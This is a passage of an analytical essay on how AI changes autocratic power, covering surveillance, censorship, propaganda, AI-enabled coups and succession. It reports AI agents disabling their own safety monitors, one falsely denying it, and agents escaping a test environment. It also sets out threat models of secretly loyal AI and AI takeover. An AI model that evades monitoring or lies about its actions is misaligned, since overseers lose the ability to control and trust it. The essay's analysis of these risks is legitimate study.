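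If the struggle for power selects for cruelty, heirs, who get power by birth rather than by fighting for it, should be kinder than founders. The Duvaliers of Haiti fit this prediction fairly well. François Duvalier's regime killed tens of thousands of people by common estimates. His son Jean-Claude's regime also tortured and murdered opponents, but it killed far fewer people.

The case of Bashar al-Asad in Syria suggests that a threat can make a ruler extremely violent even if he was not selected by a violent struggle for power. Bashar inherited power, and in his first decade he killed few people compared with his father, whose army had killed at least 10,000 in the city of Hama in 1982. After the uprising of 2011, Bashar's forces killed far more than his father's ever had. A proper test would compare the killings ordered by heirs and usurpers who faced similar threats, but no one appears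 to have done one.

### Advisers who agree with the ruler

Herd's ruler improves partly because his AI tells him the truth. Herd doubts that such an AI would flatter the ruler by accident, since a system that could not tell truth from flattery would be too weak to be very useful. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and would remember that he had asked. But Herd concedes in a footnote that rulers tend to push away people who raise painful questions, and that this habit would lead them to tell the AI to be sycophantic.

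People can also get flattery without asking for it. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading AI models and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers as better. In April of that year, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it praised users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. A ruler who kept the version he liked best could end up with a model that flattered him and believe its answers were honest.

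Cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic stop restricting how the government used its AI. This shows that governments want obedient AI, but obedient AI can still be truthful. Rulers have often wanted accurate reports about their enemies and officials, and the Kangxi emperor set up his secret letters to get them. Rulers have often also punished people who criticized them personally. A ruler with AI could get excellent information about everyone else and flattery about his own character.

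Honest advice also has less effect when the disagreement is about values. An AI could have told Louis XIV, as Vauban did, that the Huguenots' conversions were false. But Louis could have accepted this and concluded that he needed to try harder to save their souls.

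## What have autocrats done with AI so far?

Autocrats have face recognition, databases that combine many kinds of records, and language models, which read and write text. So far they have mostly used these for work their police and censors were already doing. No ruler yet has the superhuman AI that Herd and cousin_it imagine.

The newest evidence comes from AI companies, which can see some of what their users ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including several in which people linked to governments used its model Claude for surveillance.

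*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) describes cases from China, Iran and Mali. A Chinese intelligence office for religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts with a single office and an AI assistant that together produced thousands of investigations a month. Other Chinese officials used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to pick targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. Iranian users built a browser extension that secretly collected the identities of people on social networks.

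In Mali, where army officers seized power in 2020, one consultant working for the security authorities built a system that used data from the country's mobile phone operators to compile dossiers on people. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the government ran the system on its own computers with other models. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said AI was making surveillance cheaper without much changing whom governments target.

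These are cases that one company, Anthropic, noticed and chose to publish. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarizes a commentary by researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying. The researchers point out that Anthropic was unsure who was behind some of the operations, and that its report does not show that spying on exiles led to physical attacks. Chinese offices that use only Chinese models would not appear in an American company's records.

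### Merged databases and cameras

In 2025 a user with apparent links to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to monitor Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people it classed as high-risk were travelling. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) says the company could not confirm that anyone had built it.

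*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang that combines biometric and medical records with data on second-hand cars and people's utility use, movements and phone activity. A leaked government bulletin reported that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for what they called education and training, and detained another 706 as criminals.

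The technology that collected the data was advanced, but Sania and colleagues report that the government used simple rules, not machine learning, to decide whom to detain. It could detain so many people because it had built the camps and was willing to fill them on weak suspicion.

Moscow introduced a face recognition system called Sfera in its metro and presented the technology as a modern way to pay fares. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Some former protesters said officers had arrested them just before public holidays, though no protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law restricts the handling of biometric data but exempts the police and security services.

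Iran has used similar tools to make women cover their hair. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the authorities had installed face recognition at the entrance of a Tehran university and flown drones over public places to look for women with uncovered hair. They had also given police and approved volunteers an app called Nazer for reporting such women in cars. The car's owner receives a warning by text message, and the police can impound the car after a repeat violation.

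### Does it prevent unrest?

The best evidence on whether police AI works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, from demonstrations to threats of boycotts, with government contracts for face recognition. They compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

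It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because police buy more where they expect trouble. To address this, the researchers used local weather. When protests were happening elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped predict whether a prefecture would have one too. Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had bought one standard deviation more face recognition. So if such weather normally led to four extra incidents, it would lead to roughly three there.

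The reduction was about half where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. This makes it less likely that prefectures with more AI were calmer simply because they were richer or better run. But the estimated effect on unrest is much less precise than the estimated effect on purchases, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

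Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that a dictator who can't identify his most determined opponents has to use welfare and public services to keep everyone else content, so that few people will join a protest. Once he can identify those opponents, arresting them may be cheaper than paying to keep everyone else content.

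Suppose a county has 100,000 people, of whom 100 would organize protests. Welfare worth 50 yuan a person costs 5 million yuan, and jailing one person costs 10,000. If the police know who the organizers are, they can jail all 100 for 1 million yuan instead of spending 5 million on welfare. If only one in ten of the people they jail is an organizer, they have to jail 1,000 people to catch all 100. That costs 10 million yuan, so welfare is cheaper.

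Xu tested this in about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the gradual introduction of a police system called the Golden Shield. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves. Xu compared the changes in counties after they got each phase with the changes in other counties over the same years.

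| Outcome | Counties with the system, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Security spending (first phase) | 3.6 to 11.6 percent higher |
| Political prisoners (second phase) | About 0.1 more per county each year, when the average was 0.13 |
| Hospital beds (second phase) | 2.4 percent fewer |
| Grain output (second phase) | 4.7 percent lower |
| School pupils (second phase) | No clear change |

Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties that completed the first phase. The shortfall in spending on welfare, schools and farming was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security, so the extra security spending does not fully explain the shortfall.

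The results on arrests are more convincing than those on public services. Pilot and other counties had almost identical trends in political arrests before the cameras arrived. But grain output is an odd measure of a government's generosity, and it could have fallen because pilot counties were losing farmland to growing cities. The first phase also used little that anyone would now call AI. By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared, and Xu could not tell whether the police had already jailed most dissidents or people had learned to hide.

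Later research examines how citizens react to digital surveillance. According to a 2022 talk abstract in Rutgers' *China Calendar*, a follow-up study by Xu found that it discourages political participation but is unobtrusive enough to expand without much resistance. Guo and Kostka likewise note in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that authoritarian governments largely hide such controls and use propaganda to make them seem normal. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

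Surveillance also did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in Shanghai, Beijing and other heavily monitored cities demonstrated against China's Covid lockdowns. Police used phone data to trace some of the protesters afterwards. The government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks, although the virus was also spreading too fast to contain.

### What chatbots may say

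China regulates chatbot output as well as what people post. Since August 2023 the government has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard sets out how developers can check this. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set, which includes acceptable questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail.

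In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while the OpenAI and Meta models they tested refused less than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did respond, their answers were shorter and less accurate. AI companies update their models often, so these rates may have changed.

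State media can also influence foreign chatbots, because developers train them on text from the internet. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that about 1.6 percent of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training dataset shared substantial wording with Chinese state-coordinated media. When they trained a small model on more of this material, its answers became more favourable to China's government. Commercial chatbots also described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

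Russia may be trying to do this deliberately. A network of websites called Pravda publishes millions of pro-Kremlin articles a year but has few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Academics who ran their own test later that year found false claims in only 5 percent of answers. They thought chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects that few reliable sites had covered. Neither test measured whether readers believed the answers.

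Language models also help censors. In 2025 journalists reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to find sensitive posts. One example was an old saying about monkeys scattering when their tree falls, which people can use to hint that a powerful man is about to lose his followers. A list of banned words would probably miss the hint.

### Learning from people who are afraid to speak

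Censorship also affects the data that a government's own AI learns from. In 2021, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained one language system on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, and another on Baidu's censored online encyclopedia. The Wikipedia system associated "democracy" with words such as "stability", while the Baidu system associated it with "chaos". Software built on the Baidu system then rated the same news headlines about democracy more negatively than software built on the Wikipedia system.

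Fear causes a similar problem. People who censor themselves leave fewer examples of real criticism, so the dictator's dilemma also applies to AI trained on public speech. In separate research on AI censorship in China, Yang found that a system was less accurate when more repression had shaped its training data. More data of the same kind helped little, but data from freer places improved accuracy.

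A government can avoid some of this by watching what people do. Phone records can reveal who meets whom, and people are franker in private messages than in public posts, at least until they learn that the police read them. But a record that two people met does not show whether they would join a revolt.

### Cheap propaganda, few readers

In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found matching posts online with almost no audience. No video had more than four views at the end of November, and the most popular cartoon had 108.

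The user's reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local computers. Some of the tactics resembled the Stasi's. In 2023 people spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. According to the user's reports, the operation was responsible.

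AI makes propaganda easy to write but does not guarantee it an audience. A Russian network called Rybar used one request to ChatGPT to produce seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. One post, on an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, on an account with 827 followers, had 57.

### How often do the models refuse?

*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* reports that Claude also refused several requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. In another case, it first refused to write a surveillance report but later produced guidance that named ten civilians. An early attempt to test leading models systematically found the same inconsistency. Some models refused plainly authoritarian requests, but none refused in every version of the test.

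Much of the work of repression also looks like ordinary office work. A request for a model to edit a progress report or translate a message may contain no sign of its purpose. Companies can ban users when a pattern emerges, as Anthropic did in all these cases, but Klein said that some of those users had moved to open models, which anyone can download and run. Refusals therefore somewhat slow a government's work and lower its quality, but they only occasionally stop it.

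### Ruling families with AI companies

A government that owns its AI doesn't have to worry about a foreign company's bans. In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the president, is the national security adviser. By early 2026 he also chaired G42, the country's leading AI company, and MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI abroad. That January, Abu Dhabi moved ADQ, another state fund he had chaired, into a holding company under the president's son Khaled, so the family still divides its assets among several princes.

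Saudi Arabia has gone further in putting security, state investment and AI under one man. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister, dominates the security services, and chairs both the kingdom's main investment fund and Humain, the AI company that the fund launched in May 2025. In Qatar, different members of the ruling Al Thani family hold these roles. The emir's brother runs the interior ministry, while the central bank governor, another Al Thani, chairs the sovereign wealth fund, which set up an AI company called Qai in December 2025.

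There is little public evidence of how Gulf security services use language models, so the ruling families' ownership of AI companies does not show that they use them for repression. The families also depend on the United States for advanced chips, and the American government could refuse future orders. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

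### The work that people still do

Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, but a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the software replaced some patrols and created work for people who could interpret its results. In the cases Anthropic found, a few employees could supervise reports that once needed teams of analysts.

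People still decide whom the state treats as a threat. Officials in Xinjiang chose the rules for marking someone as suspicious, and Chinese officials decided which opinions counted as sensitive before Claude rated anyone's posts. Other people supply the data and keep the systems running. Mali's consultant needed records from the mobile phone operators, whose staff could in principle have refused or delayed, though a military government can punish them for it.

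Governments also need people to carry out force. Software can flag a petitioner's train ticket, but officers have to stop the petitioner at the station. Xinjiang's camps needed guards, and when Chinese officials picked people for questioning, someone had to question them. In the Moscow metro, police officers make the arrests after cameras recognize protesters' faces.

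## Which limits on rulers would advanced AI remove?

Advanced AI here means systems that can do most of the work of officials, analysts, soldiers and workers. Such systems could also make the arrests that Moscow's police now make. A ruler who had them might no longer depend on other people for force, information, labour or an orderly succession, though the case is much stronger for some of these than for others.

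### An army that obeys one man

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest argument about force. Dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse illegal or cruel orders. The report describes three ways AI could remove this dependence. A leader could replace his staff with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone who builds AI could make it secretly loyal to himself while it appears to serve the state. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a takeover.

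A ruler could openly acquire robot soldiers that obey him, without a conspiracy. In one scenario, a country that fears war buys them in a hurry. Its head of state, the lawful commander-in-chief, wants them to follow his orders. The makers train the robots to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first, and some of the robots later carry out an illegal order. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that current American law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president.

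A plotter could seize power by controlling only part of the army. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that coups depend on what soldiers expect one another to do. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, and none want to be on the losing side. So plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won, and if no one objects, they do win. Some gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks controlling a tenth of an automated force would be enough, provided the rest was designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

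AI could also help a ruler keep power after taking it. Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who seized power and later handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. A ruler with capable enough AI could replace the people who stopped cooperating, and then his own allies, including those who had helped him take over.

Machines that could replace soldiers do not exist yet. They would have to search buildings, hold streets, repair one another and keep working when an enemy jammed their signals. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, a cost that could fall below $1 with mass production. But a cheap robot is useful to a ruler only if it can do a soldier's job. Until robots can, an army with thousands of drones still needs people to arm, fuel and guard them.

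### The new palace guard

A ruler who no longer needed soldiers would still need the people who built, ran and supplied his AI. They could turn on him, as the Praetorian Guard turned on several Roman emperors. They would be far fewer than an army but could do more damage, because a change to the software could affect every machine at once. Forethought considers senior executives of AI companies the people most likely to build hidden loyalties into AI. Inspectors might not find these loyalties, especially if the company's AI was much more capable than the inspectors' AI.

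Rulers would probably respond as they did to unreliable generals, by dividing military power. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept several rival forces. Forethought recommends that democracies buy military AI from several independent companies so that no one company could control it all, and an autocrat could do the same to protect himself. This would work less well if the companies all used the same AI to design their products, because the products might then share weaknesses.

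Suppose a ruler has 100 battalions, each with a 10 percent chance of turning against him. If they decide independently, there is almost no chance that more than half will turn at once. If all 100 run the same software and turn together, there is a 10 percent chance that he will lose his whole army. Human soldiers fall somewhere in between, because a mutiny can spread. In Petrograd in 1917, one spread from a single regiment to most of the garrison in a day.

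In an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, Hadshar points out that a well-meaning company might secretly keep the ability to switch off its systems in case a government used them to seize power. Audits for hidden loyalties would help prevent a coup by the company, but would also remove this check on the government.

Governments already rely on such suppliers. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) quotes a Palantir executive as saying in 2021 that the data company wanted to be "the US government's central operating system". Veitch argues that autocracies are just as likely as democracies to lose control of the AI they adopt. That may be true of the technology, but autocrats have more power over the people who supply it, because they can jail an executive or put a prince in charge of the company.

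Foreign chipmakers are outside an autocrat's control and could stop supplying him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore recommends spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. An embargo would slow an autocrat down, but the chips he already had would keep working for years.

Dependence on suppliers would therefore limit a ruler who buys his AI much more than one who makes his own. If AI systems also did the research, engineering and chipmaking, even a ruler who makes his own AI might depend on only a handful of people.

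### Would the machines obey?

The ruler's AI might not do what he wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent, which was fixing a testing system and had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the false denial.

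OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Either explanation would worry a ruler who relied on such systems to guard him. The Korea Times also reports that a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July. Saddam kept his officers apart because he feared a coup, and a ruler would have the same reason to fear AI agents that act together.

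Unreliable AI would endanger the ruler without necessarily helping his subjects. Soldiers have often refused to fire because the people in the crowd were like them, but none of OpenAI's agents was refusing a cruel order. If AI that only pretended to be loyal helped a ruler seize power and later overthrew him, a case Forethought considers, his subjects would then be ruled by the AI.

Developers would have to train AI to refuse to shoot protesters. Forethought suggests training AI to follow the law and to reject orders that would help a coup. This could protect a democracy, but it would do little for people whose ruler already writes the laws.

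### Reports without frightened officials

AI could let a ruler bypass the officials who lie to him by measuring harvests from satellite images and tracking prices through electronic payments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put real pressure on the government. They add that AI systems, if the state can control them, do not take bribes, build their own followings or challenge orders out of conviction.

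This argument is stronger for information about crops than for information about loyalty. To find hidden opponents, an AI would have to predict from people's messages and movements what they would do in a situation they had never faced. In East Germany in 1989, many people did not know that they would march until others did. An AI might learn something from smaller protests, but it would have few good examples because revolutions are rare and each government handles unrest differently.

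A ruler might also reject accurate reports, as Stalin did with the 1937 census. An AI analyst has no career or family to protect, which removes the usual reason for lying. But the ruler can still end up with false reports if he favors systems whose predictions he likes. Suppose five AI systems predict harvests of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 110 million tons, and the true harvest will be 80. If he keeps the one that predicts 110 and has engineers retrain the others to resemble it, all five may overestimate the harvest next year.

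Relying on one AI adviser also creates a new danger. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army takes advice from the same AI system. A group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell everyone at the same moment that the army supports their coup. The message serves the same purpose as a broadcast from Singh's captured radio station, but each soldier gets it from an adviser he trusts.

### Income without taxpayers

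Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of the American economy for more than a century. If AI did the work, most of that money would go to the owners of AI, and governments would tax those owners instead of workers.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare income from AI with income from oil. They argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organizations' power. Oil weakens the first reason. They expect AI to weaken it further, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue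 in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

For AI to have this effect, it would have to do nearly all paid work, including physical work, and a few owners would have to keep most of the profits. The second condition is uncertain because AI companies have to keep improving their products or lose customers to competitors. Oil producers face less of this pressure, since the oil is already in the ground and nobody can invent a cheaper version of a country's oil field. If competition drove AI prices down, much of the benefit would go to the users of AI. A ruler could still tax that benefit, but he would have to collect from many businesses.

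Even rulers who get their income from oil rather than taxpayers do not always neglect their people. The Intelligence Curse discusses research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of about $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to the threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power during a left-wing rebellion.

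Drago and Laine reply that an AI state could detect nearly every serious threat and defeat an uprising with drones, and that a ruler who had bought off his people could always return to repression. Their argument about labour therefore depends on their argument about force, because a ruler who did not need workers but could not count on his robots to stop a revolt would still have a good reason to keep people fed and reasonably content.

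Drago and Laine think democracy offers a better way out. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. They also cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not. That is encouraging for democracies but doesn't help people who already live under an autocrat.

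Sharing income from AI with citizens would not necessarily protect their rights. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if citizens live on payments from the state, the state gains power over them. Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament in 2024 even though Kuwaiti citizens receive generous state benefits.

Losing economic value would most hurt people who can now refuse to work, such as skilled employees and strikers. Russian serfs and the Congolese under Leopold II could not refuse, so being needed did little for them. Machines might even have spared them, since Leopold would have had no reason to flog villagers for rubber that robots could gather. But a ruler might still want their land. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Native Americans around the Great Lakes fared badly once settlers wanted their land more than their furs.

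Unemployed citizens could threaten a ruler. They could no longer strike, but they would have time to protest and no jobs to lose. Forethought lists mass job losses among the upheavals that could make coups more likely. A ruler might be in the most danger midway through the transition. If AI replaces office workers before it replaces police, he will have to rely on human officers to control crowds of unemployed graduates, and some officers will have relatives in the crowd.

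People may not be angry, though. Hadshar described to Qureshi a future America in which elections continue, candidates compete to offer the best payments, and voters are happy because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what people read.

### After the ruler's death

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the main reason totalitarian regimes, which try to control all of life, have not lasted. In Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that China changed course after Mao. He therefore considers any technology that solves the succession problem a great danger.

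Longer life would remove one limit on how long a ruler can stay in power. Caplan estimated an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he did not age. Anders Sandberg, a later guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, disagreed. He had used data on political leaders to estimate that stopping ageing would extend authoritarian rulers' average time in power by only about four years, from roughly twelve, because most lose power to rivals before old age would end their rule.

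But an average can hide the very long reigns that matter most. Suppose that 98 of 100 unageing dictators last 16 years each and the other two last 1,000. Those two would account for more than half of the group's combined years in power. AI could also protect a ruler from the rivals who now remove most dictators, and old age would then end a larger share of reigns than it does in Sandberg's data. Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine or better methods of keeping power may explain the rise.

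A ruler might also leave an AI in charge after death. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how founders could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and give that AI the power to do so. They would store copies of the AI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. When newer systems took over the work, the original AI would check that their goals had not changed. The article compares this to bringing back the ghosts of the American founders to settle what their constitution means.

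The AI would have to keep its goals through many upgrades and apply them to things the founder never imagined. If Louis XIV had ordered an AI to keep heresy out of France, it would eventually have had to decide how the order applied to television. Anyone who could influence such decisions would have some of an heir's power. The ruler would also be at risk during his lifetime, because he would have built a successor that could govern without him.

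80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, estimates a less than 1 percent chance that a totalitarian regime lasting millennia or longer will arise in roughly the next century. It expects strong resistance from others, and gives a dictator who has the technology and tries to make his rule permanent only a 5 percent chance of success. Caplan, in Econlib (2008), estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about half a percent per century, which is also below 1 percent. Both estimates are guesses because there are no past cases to count.

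### Rivals abroad

Other states can end a regime that nobody inside it can remove. Hadshar points out that foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union lost a long and very visible competition with countries run differently. Caplan says that to keep up with its rivals, a totalitarian state has to let future leaders learn about them, and some of those leaders lose faith in the system. An AI successor designed to keep the founder's beliefs would not lose them by learning about rival states.

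Rival states would still have armies, and they would have AI too, so they would remain a limit on the ruler unless one country got far enough ahead to defeat all the others. Caplan worries more that countries will choose a world government, perhaps to prevent some other catastrophe, and that a dictator will then take it over. Hadshar suggests that rulers could divide the world among themselves and have AI enforce the deal for ever, though she is unsure that the technology would allow it.

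But competition might not help these rulers' subjects. States once had to educate people and win their loyalty to fight and trade successfully. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI did the fighting and producing, competition would push states to rely on people even less. A reader of Forethought's article asked what would happen if several undying rulers or institutions with different values fought one another. They might evolve through something like natural selection, which would make the future less fixed but not necessarily kinder.

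### Who holds the controls?

A ruler with sole control of advanced AI would resemble a personalist dictator in that no party, army or family could overrule him. Like a secure hereditary ruler, he might also have little to fear from his generals. But a king with an accepted heir was safe partly because his supporters expected to keep their positions after his death. The AI ruler would be safe because he would need no supporters, whereas dictators and kings both depended on them.

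A ruler who controlled advanced AI would also need relatives less as commanders, as European kings did once they had modern armies and administrations. A family council would lose its power to restrain him, as the Saudi council did when Mohammed bin Salman's branch took over the other princes' forces. Control of AI could end a council's power much faster, unless the family divided that control among its members from the start.

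Suppose five branches of a ruling family each hold an electronic key, and the robot army obeys any order that three branches approve with their keys. The king can't use the army to arrest a cousin without the consent of two other branches. But if three branches can also change the rule, he needs the other two only once, to give him sole control. They should refuse, because he could then turn on them, but he might still get their consent through fear or bribery.

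If the AI enforced a rule that nobody could change, the king could credibly promise his relatives that he would not take back their share of power when he became stronger. Dictators have never been able to make that promise credibly, and it could make dynastic rule more stable than it has ever been. The rule would protect ordinary people only if some of them also held keys to the AI.

Advanced AI would change hereditary succession. A king could keep all power until he died and have the AI then transfer it to his son. The son could not raise an army against his father, but killing him would give the son full control. If medicine kept the king alive indefinitely, the son could not expect to inherit by waiting. An heir's ability would matter less than in the past, because even Charles II of Spain might have governed competently with good AI advisers. The heir's values would matter more, since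 fewer people could refuse to carry out his orders.

If the ruler died without naming a successor, power might pass to whoever could get into the AI system first, which could as easily be an engineer as a relative.

| Historical pattern | Cause | Would the cause remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers overthrew rulers | Rulers needed armed people, who could act together | Not if robots replaced soldiers, but people who could alter the robots would pose a similar danger |
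| Troops refused to fire on crowds | They sympathized with the crowd or feared later punishment | Not for robots, unless developers trained them to refuse |
| Rulers promoted loyal mediocrities | Able subordinates were better at choosing when to betray them | Only for the people who build and supervise the AI |
| Officials sent false reports | They feared punishment and wanted promotion | Less, but a ruler who kept only AI that pleased him would bring the problem back |
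| Revolutions surprised rulers | People hid their views or did not know what they would do | Partly, because AI could uncover hidden views more easily than predict undecided people |
| Rulers killed many harmless people as possible enemies | They were afraid and could not tell who their enemies were | Less with good information, but a ruler's fear could outlast the danger |
| Rulers killed people whom their ideology condemned | They believed these people were evil or dangerous | Yes, and AI would make the victims easier to find |
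| Rulers looked after some workers and taxpayers | They needed people who could refuse or leave | Not if AI did nearly all the work |
| Rulers forced people to work | They wanted labour that people would not give freely | Mostly not, though rulers might still want people's land |
| Some oil-rich rulers were generous | They feared unrest | Yes, until AI could reliably put down a revolt |
| Supporters deserted ageing rulers | They had to think about the next ruler | Not if the ruler needed no supporters, although he would still die unless medicine prevented it |
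| Ruling families restrained or replaced kings | Relatives controlled troops and ministries | Only if the family divided control of the AI |
| Foreign states defeated or outlasted regimes | Several states had comparable power | Yes, unless one state got far ahead or all of them came under one government |
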